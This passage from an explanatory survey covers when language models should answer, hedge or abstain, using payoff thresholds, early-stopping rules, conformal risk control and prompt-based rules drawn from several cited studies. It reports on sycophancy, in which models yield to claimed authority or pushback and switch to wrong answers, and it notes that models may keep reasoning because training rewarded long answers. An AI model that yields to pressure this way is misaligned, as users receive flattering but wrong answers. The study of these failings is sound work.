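The gains against claimed authority were small because the models already resisted it well. The larger reduction for suggested wrong answers is more impressive because the training included no pressure of that form, but the models still yielded more than half the time. Training didn't help when users said how much effort or commitment they had put into an opinion. Mohsin and colleagues also report no improvement in two other kinds of sycophancy: accepting a user's framing of a problem and taking the user's side on a moral question. To resist these, a model must challenge the premise of a request, which the training didn't teach.

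After training, the models' replies to opposing passages differed more than before, so the models were responding more to the evidence and had not simply become stubborn. The reinforcement learning was essential. The initial stage, which only trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate replies given without pressure, lowered the share of factual replies that kept their position under the strongest pressure from 95.3% to 80.9%. The full training raised it to 97.1%.

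The penalty for hedging treats phrases such as "the evidence is mixed" as a sign of giving in. This makes sense when the supplied passage clearly supports one side, but when the evidence really is mixed, it discourages an honest answer, much as accuracy benchmarks do. A model trained this way might resist pressure better but become less willing to admit that it doesn't know. Mohsin and colleagues did not measure calibration or abstention, so they could not tell whether this happened.

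## How to set a threshold for answering, hedging or abstaining under a budget

Training sets how readily a model answers in general, but the best threshold depends on what happens after it answers or abstains. The break-even rule described earlier gave abstention a score of zero, but in practice abstaining can do harm, or some good if a person or a stronger model then takes over the question.

### When silence has a cost

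Let abstaining be worth u, while a correct answer is still worth 1 and a wrong one −L. Answering is better when p − L(1 − p) is greater than u, which rearranges to

p > (L + u)/(1 + L).

With L = 3 and a score of 0 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.75, as before. If abstaining loses 1 point, u is −1 and the threshold falls to 0.5. If abstaining passes the question to an expert whose help is worth 0.4 points after accounting for the delay, the threshold rises to 0.85.

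Suppose a caller asks which valve shuts off a gas leak. Gas keeps escaping until the caller gets an answer, so a real emergency can justify a lower threshold. But emergencies can also raise L. If turning the wrong valve would make the leak much worse, so that L is 9, the threshold is 0.8 even with a 1-point penalty for silence, which is stricter than the ordinary 0.75.

Impatience alone changes the threshold very little. A user who writes "just answer" in capitals may be annoyed if the model abstains, but if that annoyance takes 0.1 points off the score for abstaining, the threshold only falls from 0.75 to 0.725. Information about the stakes, such as a user's explanation that an ambulance is twenty minutes away, is a much better reason to change the threshold.

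An operator can use the formula with rough values. If abstaining carries no penalty, any L between 2 and 5 gives a threshold between 0.67 and 0.83.

### Where a hedge fits

A hedged answer is usually worth less than a plain one when it is right, because the user has to check it or act more cautiously. It also does less harm when it is wrong. Suppose a hedge scores 0.6 when right and −0.6 when wrong, with L = 3 and no penalty for abstaining. Its expected score is 1.2p − 0.6, compared with 4p − 3 for a plain answer.

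| Confidence | Plain answer | Hedge | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.40 | −0.12 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.12 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0 | Hedge |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 | Plain answer |

The model should abstain when its calibrated confidence is below 0.5, hedge from 0.5 to about 0.86, and answer plainly above that. If a token limit lowers its confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, it should switch from a plain answer to a hedged one.

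For a hedge that earns h when right and loses k when wrong, the two thresholds are

hedge instead of abstaining: p > (k + u)/(h + k)

answer plainly instead of hedging: p > (L − k)/(1 − h + L − k).

The second formula doesn't contain u, so penalizing silence lowers the threshold for hedging without changing the threshold for a plain answer. If silence loses 1 point in the example, hedging is better than silence at any confidence, because even a wrong hedge loses only 0.6. The threshold for a plain answer is still 0.86.

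Hedging helps only if users act on the warning. If they mostly ignore it, a wrong hedge might lose 2 points instead of 0.6. Hedging would then beat abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.77, but a plain answer beats a hedge above 0.71, so hedging would never be the best choice.

### Whether to keep reasoning

A model that still has tokens left can also reason further before deciding. Suppose L = 3, abstaining scores 0, hedging is unavailable, and the model is 65% confident. Answering now would score −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better. One more step of reasoning would raise its confidence to 90% or lower it to 40%, with equal probability. At 90% it would answer, for an expected score of 0.6, and at 40% it would abstain. The step therefore raises the expected score from 0 to 0.3, before subtracting any penalty for the tokens it uses.

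The model should take the step if the penalty for doing so is 0.05, but abstain immediately if it is 0.35. It should also abstain if no budget remains, because 65% confidence is still too low to justify answering.

In general, the net value of a step is

expected best score after the step − best score now − cost of the step.

A step that could only move confidence to 60% or 70% would add nothing here, because the model would abstain either way. The option to hedge also makes further reasoning less valuable. With the hedge from the table, the model could already score 0.18 at 65% confidence, so the step to 90% or 40% would add only 0.12.

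Looking one step ahead isn't always enough. Suppose the model is at 50%, and the next step is equally likely to lead to 65% or 35%. Neither is high enough to answer. But from 65%, a second step could lead to 90% or 40% as before, and would be worth 0.25 after subtracting 0.05 for taking the step. The model has a half chance of reaching 65%, so the first step is worth 0.125, which is more than the 0.05 subtracted for taking it. The model should therefore continue if it has two steps left, but abstain if it has only one. The falling bounds in the earlier coin example also came from working back from the limit.

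*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) makes the same comparison between expected improvement and required resources for reasoning models. It points out that a model may keep writing after the benefit becomes small if its training rewarded features of long answers. The paper proposes measuring the benefit by running the same model on the same question with randomly assigned reasoning budgets. If accuracy rises with the budget, extra reasoning helps on average, even though some long attempts still fail.

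Whether a step is worth taking depends partly on what else the computer could be doing. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a formula for the reward given up, which multiplies the time a strategy takes by the rate at which the system could otherwise earn rewards. If a server could earn 0.01 points a second from other requests, a five-second step gives up 0.05 points. If demand raises that rate to 0.07, the same step gives up 0.35 points, and the model in the example should stop. A busy server is therefore a good reason to reason less, but it doesn't lower the confidence needed to answer.

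These calculations require calibrated confidence. In the example, the two possible results average 65%, the same as the starting value, as calibration requires. If a model's confidence usually rises as it writes, whether or not its answer is right, its starting confidence was too low or its later confidence is too high. The calculation would then favor steps that raise the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

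### Abstaining partway through an answer

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose dynamic value-thresholding, a way to stop unpromising attempts early. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns a fixed reward r. At each token, the method estimates V, the probability that the finished answer will be correct given the text so far. If V is below r, the model abstains.

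The reward r is equivalent to the threshold in the payoff rule. Adding L to the payoffs 1, −L and u, then dividing by 1 + L, gives 1, 0 and (L + u)/(1 + L), the last of which is r. With L = 3 and u = 0, r is 0.75.

The paper's equations imply that a higher r generally saves more computation and gives higher selective accuracy, although its text attributes the higher accuracy to a lower r. Suppose four attempts have V values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With r = 0.5, the model finishes three, with an average accuracy of 77%. With r = 0.75, it finishes only two, and the average rises to 85%. A higher r also lowers coverage. In the experiments, selective accuracy rose as the models abstained more, which is consistent with the equations.

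A second problem is that V, the chance of success if the model always gives the answer it reaches, leaves out the option to reason a little more and abstain later. In the earlier example, V is 0.65 and r is 0.75, so the method stops at once, although another step was worth taking even with a penalty of 0.05 for that step. Davidov and colleagues include this "option value of waiting" when they compare their method with waiting until a fixed token. But they also say the method meets their general condition for an optimal policy. This example is an exception, because that condition counts later chances to abstain.

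They prove that the method is optimal when the underlying model is itself the best possible one, which is a very demanding assumption. In their framework, such a model would write a correct answer to every question that has one, so it would learn nothing by waiting. The framework also does not penalize token use, so a model loses nothing in its score by finishing its reasoning before deciding whether to abstain. The case for stopping early therefore depends on the value of saving tokens.

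The method still worked well in practice. The researchers trained a small network to estimate V from the internal activations of two models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows selective accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition math problems, when the models abstained on 90% of them.

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Best method deciding before the answer | Best method deciding at token 100 | Dynamic method |
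|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Phi-3-mini's improved accuracy of 64% is still below the break-even point for L = 3, so its remaining answers would lose points on average, while Qwen's would gain points.

When the dynamic method abstained, it stopped, on average, in the first half of the response. It saved somewhat fewer tokens than deciding from the question alone, because it needed some of the reasoning before it could decide. The main comparison didn't include a method that decided after the whole answer, so it doesn't show how much deciding early reduced accuracy.

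Under a token limit, V should mean the chance of finishing correctly within that limit. An estimator trained on runs with 8,000 tokens could be much too optimistic when only 2,000 are available. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) handles the limit with two thresholds. It stops reasoning at the upper threshold when the model seems to have found the answer, and at the lower one when the model seems unlikely to find it before the budget ends.

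### Stopping when a question looks unanswerable

In the ladder problem described earlier, the model wrote that information was missing and then continued. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such remarks to decide when to stop reasoning. They compared reasoning on ordinary mathematics problems and on versions that lacked information, and compiled 102 telltale phrases, such as "impossible to determine". They developed two rules that each check the reasoning every 250 tokens.

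The first rule stops a model when the phrases appear much more often than they do on answerable questions. If the gaps between phrases average μ tokens with a standard deviation of σ, the number expected after t tokens is about t/μ. The rule converts the actual number, N, into

Z = (N − t/μ)/√(tσ²/μ³).

Suppose μ and σ are both 200. After 1,000 tokens, the model should have used about 5 phrases, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If it has used 12, Z is 3.1. A single check with a 5% chance of a false alarm would require a Z of 1.64. Repeated checks give more chances for a false alarm, so with eight checks the rule requires a Z of about 2.5, and it would stop here. Xie and colleagues call this an approximation because it treats the gaps between phrases and the repeated checks as independent.

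Their second rule, maxwise, avoids those assumptions. At each check, it divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far, and it records the highest value each answerable calibration question reaches. With 99 calibration questions and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of these maximums. A new answerable question has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration questions, a condition explained below. The threshold already accounts for repeated checks because each maximum covers every check in a run.

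The researchers calibrated both rules on school mathematics problems and tested them with 12 reasoning models on other problem sets. The table shows the share of questions on which each method stopped the model. UMWP consists of word problems, and the MMLU questions cover more advanced mathematics.

| Method | UMWP, answerable | UMWP, unanswerable | MMLU, answerable | MMLU, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
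| Length limit | 0.6% | 8.6% | 12.9% | 39.9% |
| Entropy of possible answers | 1.3% | 15.3% | 2.6% | 15.3% |
| Phrase gaps | 2.9% | 46.8% | 0.8% | 66.4% |
| Maxwise | 5.5% | 48.7% | 2.6% | 75.3% |

Length was a poor signal because models wrote more on harder MMLU questions, even when those questions had answers. A classifier trained on internal activations also transferred badly. With Qwen3-14B, it wrongly stopped the model on 40.6% of answerable MMLU questions, compared with 6.0% for maxwise.

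Whether these rules are worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If L = 3 and a model without the rule would answer every question and get all the answerable ones right, then at maxwise's MMLU rates, stopping is worthwhile when more than about 1.2% of questions are unanswerable. The required share is even lower if the model gets some answerable questions wrong.

The rules don't limit how many wrong answers a model gives. For example, a model that confidently recalls a false birthday may never write a phrase that triggers a stop. The rules may also work less well with small token budgets. Both caught fewer unanswerable UMWP questions, partly because many responses ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

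### Capping the rate of wrong answers

Some operators want to keep the error rate below a fixed limit instead of assigning a penalty to each error. Conformal risk control, which Chen and Li used to set their cutoffs in the token-limit experiments, keeps the error rate below that limit on average.

The model first answers n labelled problems with its settings fixed. Each answer is scored by how surprising its tokens were, with lower scores indicating more confidence. The cutoff is the jth-lowest score among the wrong answers, where j is (n + 1)α rounded down and α is the highest acceptable share of problems answered wrongly. The system then gives a new answer only if its score is below the cutoff.

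With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% limit, j is 19, so the cutoff lets through at most 18 of the wrong calibration answers. If one new problem is added to the 300, a wrong answer to it gets through only if it is among the 19 least surprising wrong answers in the combined set. If the new problem is equally likely to occupy any of the 301 places, the chance that the model answers it wrongly and the answer gets through is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

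This argument needs exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration problems and the new one wouldn't change the probability of the results. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general theorem, which covers any loss between 0 and 1 that can't increase as the rule becomes more cautious. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated.

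The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new problems, so the error rate in a particular deployment can exceed the limit. In Chen and Li's tests, the error rate was within the target in 28 of 36 settings.

The limit also applies to wrong answers as a share of all problems, including those the system abstains on. On Omni-MATH at the lower token limit, the trained Qwen3-8B with a cutoff met its 6.5% target, but about 26% of the answers it gave were wrong. With L = 3, it would score slightly worse than a system that always abstained.

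It is harder to guarantee a low error rate among the answers a system gives. Withholding a right answer can raise that rate, so the basic theorem doesn't apply. Chen and Li also tried a stricter method for this. With ten possible cutoffs, it needs at least 44 accepted calibration answers, all correct, to support a 10% error limit with 90% confidence. On Omni-MATH, it could certify only 3 of 72 combinations of model, token limit and error limit, and all three had a 30% error limit.

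Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much abstention such a limit requires. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share μ of all questions, and at most a share α of its given answers may be wrong. Even if it could identify its errors perfectly, it would have to abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the questions. For example, a model that is wrong 40% of the time must abstain on at least a third of questions to reach a 10% error rate. If it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it can give only about 6.7 wrong answers before exceeding the limit.

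Using a smaller model to save computation can raise the minimum abstention rate. On a test of extracting names from text, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average error of 24%, so it had to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases to keep the average error on the rest within 10%. The 3-billion-parameter version had an average error of 42%, which raised the minimum to 35.6%. A real system would have to abstain more often because its confidence scores don't identify every error.

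An error limit can also make a system abstain when answering would be worthwhile. Suppose a calibrated model is 95% sure of 50 answers and 80% sure of another 50. With L = 3, the model scores 50 points if it gives all 100 answers, but 12.5% of them are wrong. To meet a 10% error limit, it must withhold half of the less certain answers, which lowers its score to 45. An operator who knows the penalty for an error should generally use the payoff rule, but one who must meet a fixed error rate should accept the lower score.

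### Why pressure can void the guarantee

The guarantee fails under conditions that the calibration data didn't include. Suppose an operator calibrates a model on ordinary questions, and the cutoff lets through wrong answers to 6% of them. In use, people object to some right answers, and on another 10% of questions the model switches to a wrong answer with a surprise score low enough to pass the cutoff. The error rate rises to 16%, although the model and the cutoff haven't changed. This could easily happen, because models in the conformity experiments often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers after pushback.

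A tighter token limit can also break the guarantee by changing which answers are wrong or how confident the model is in them. Chen and Li prove that the error rate under new conditions is at most α plus the largest increase, at any cutoff, in the share of wrong answers that get through. This bound is useful only if the operator can measure or limit that increase.

In Kotte's tests, confidence cutoffs calibrated on one dataset missed a 10% error target in 14 of 16 transfers to another. The new datasets were much harder, with base error rates of 40% to 84%, so a model would have had to abstain often to meet the target. Kotte reports the same number of failures for a method that adjusts its threshold after each answer. But the formula printed in the paper lowers the confidence threshold after too many errors, which would let more answers through, so it is unclear how well a correctly adjusted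 threshold would have done.

Kotte proves that if a deployed system learns whether an answer was right only when it gives that answer, only a method that always abstains can guarantee the error rate under arbitrary changes. A monitor that also learned whether withheld answers were right met the error-rate target in all 16 transfers by abstaining whenever it couldn't certify the error rate. Few ordinary services could get that information, because somebody would have to check answers that users never saw.

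Separate thresholds for different kinds of question can help if the operator knows in advance how the mix of questions may change. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* made the mix harder after calibration. A single threshold exceeded its error limit in 31% to 39% of trials, while separate thresholds for groups of questions kept errors at or near the limit. In another test, the greater protection from setting thresholds by subject and difficulty lowered the share of questions answered from 85% to 48%.

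*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) instead gives more weight to the calibration examples that best match current conditions. Weighting can't replace missing examples, so if none of the calibration conversations include pushback, it can't show how pushback affects the model.

An operator who expects pressure should collect separate calibration data for each token limit, deadline and type of pushback. The operator should base the cutoff on the answers the model gives after the pressure, since its earlier confidence may no longer apply. Users in the calibration data should behave like real ones, including any who keep rephrasing a question until the model answers.

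### Giving the model a written rule

Users of an ordinary chat service may be unable to set a cutoff or inspect the model's activations, but they can write a rule in the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that asked for a confidence rating, stated the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and listed principles such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

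In the main tests, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. The break-even threshold is therefore (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer.

The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The targeting score is the share of errors the model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. The last column applies the stated payoffs to the published rates.

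| Prompt | Answered | Answers that were right | Targeting score | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 64.5% | 0.44 | 34 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 57% | 0.33 | 20 |
| Without principles | 68% | 58% | 0.38 | 24 |
| Without confidence rating | 25% | 74% | 0.30 | 42 |
| Only told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 78% | 0.35 | 45 |

Zong and colleagues favour the full prompt because it has the highest targeting score, and they say the versions with low coverage led to too much abstention. But under the payoffs in the prompt, the full version led to too little. Answers given with it were right less than 70% of the time, so abstaining on every question, which earns 40 points, would have scored more. The targeting score doesn't include the payoffs, so it can't show whether a model has chosen the right threshold.

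Adding the principles to the confidence rating and payoffs raised the score from 24 to 34 points, and no single principle accounted for the whole increase.

The short instruction to say "I don't know" scored best with GPT-5 mini, but it made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of questions. Compared with withholding the same number of answers, chosen by lowest stated confidence, the full prompt improved the targeting score by 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but lowered it by 8% for GPT-5 mini.

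Models also respond poorly to the size of a stated penalty. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have moved the threshold from 0.7 to above 0.99, but GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its errors before the change and 47% after it. When abstaining earned 40 points, it was better than even a certain right answer. GPT-5 mini then withheld 78% of its errors, but still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. It seemed to treat the reward as general encouragement to abstain rather than use it to calculate a threshold.

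Stating the consequences of a wrong answer in the prompt can also help with unanswerable questions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered image-based science and mathematics questions so that some no longer had a reliable answer. One prompt allowed models to abstain, and another also warned them of the consequences of answering wrongly.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable: abstained, warning | Answerable: right, ordinary prompt | Answerable: right, warning |
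|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |

The warning greatly increased Claude's correct abstention with almost no loss of accuracy on answerable questions, but Claude still answered more than half of the unanswerable ones. Without the warning, adding a second copy of the model to check each answer raised Claude's correct abstention to 82.9% but cut its accuracy on answerable questions to 38.2%.

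An operator should therefore choose a written rule by testing several versions on labelled questions and scoring them with the real payoffs. A rule for use under pressure could require the model to lower its threshold only when the user describes harm from waiting, to hedge when a plain answer would be too risky, and to reconsider an answer when an objection contains evidence. Neither Zong and colleagues nor Madhusudhan and colleagues tested their prompts with deadlines or insistent users, so the operator's test would need to include both.
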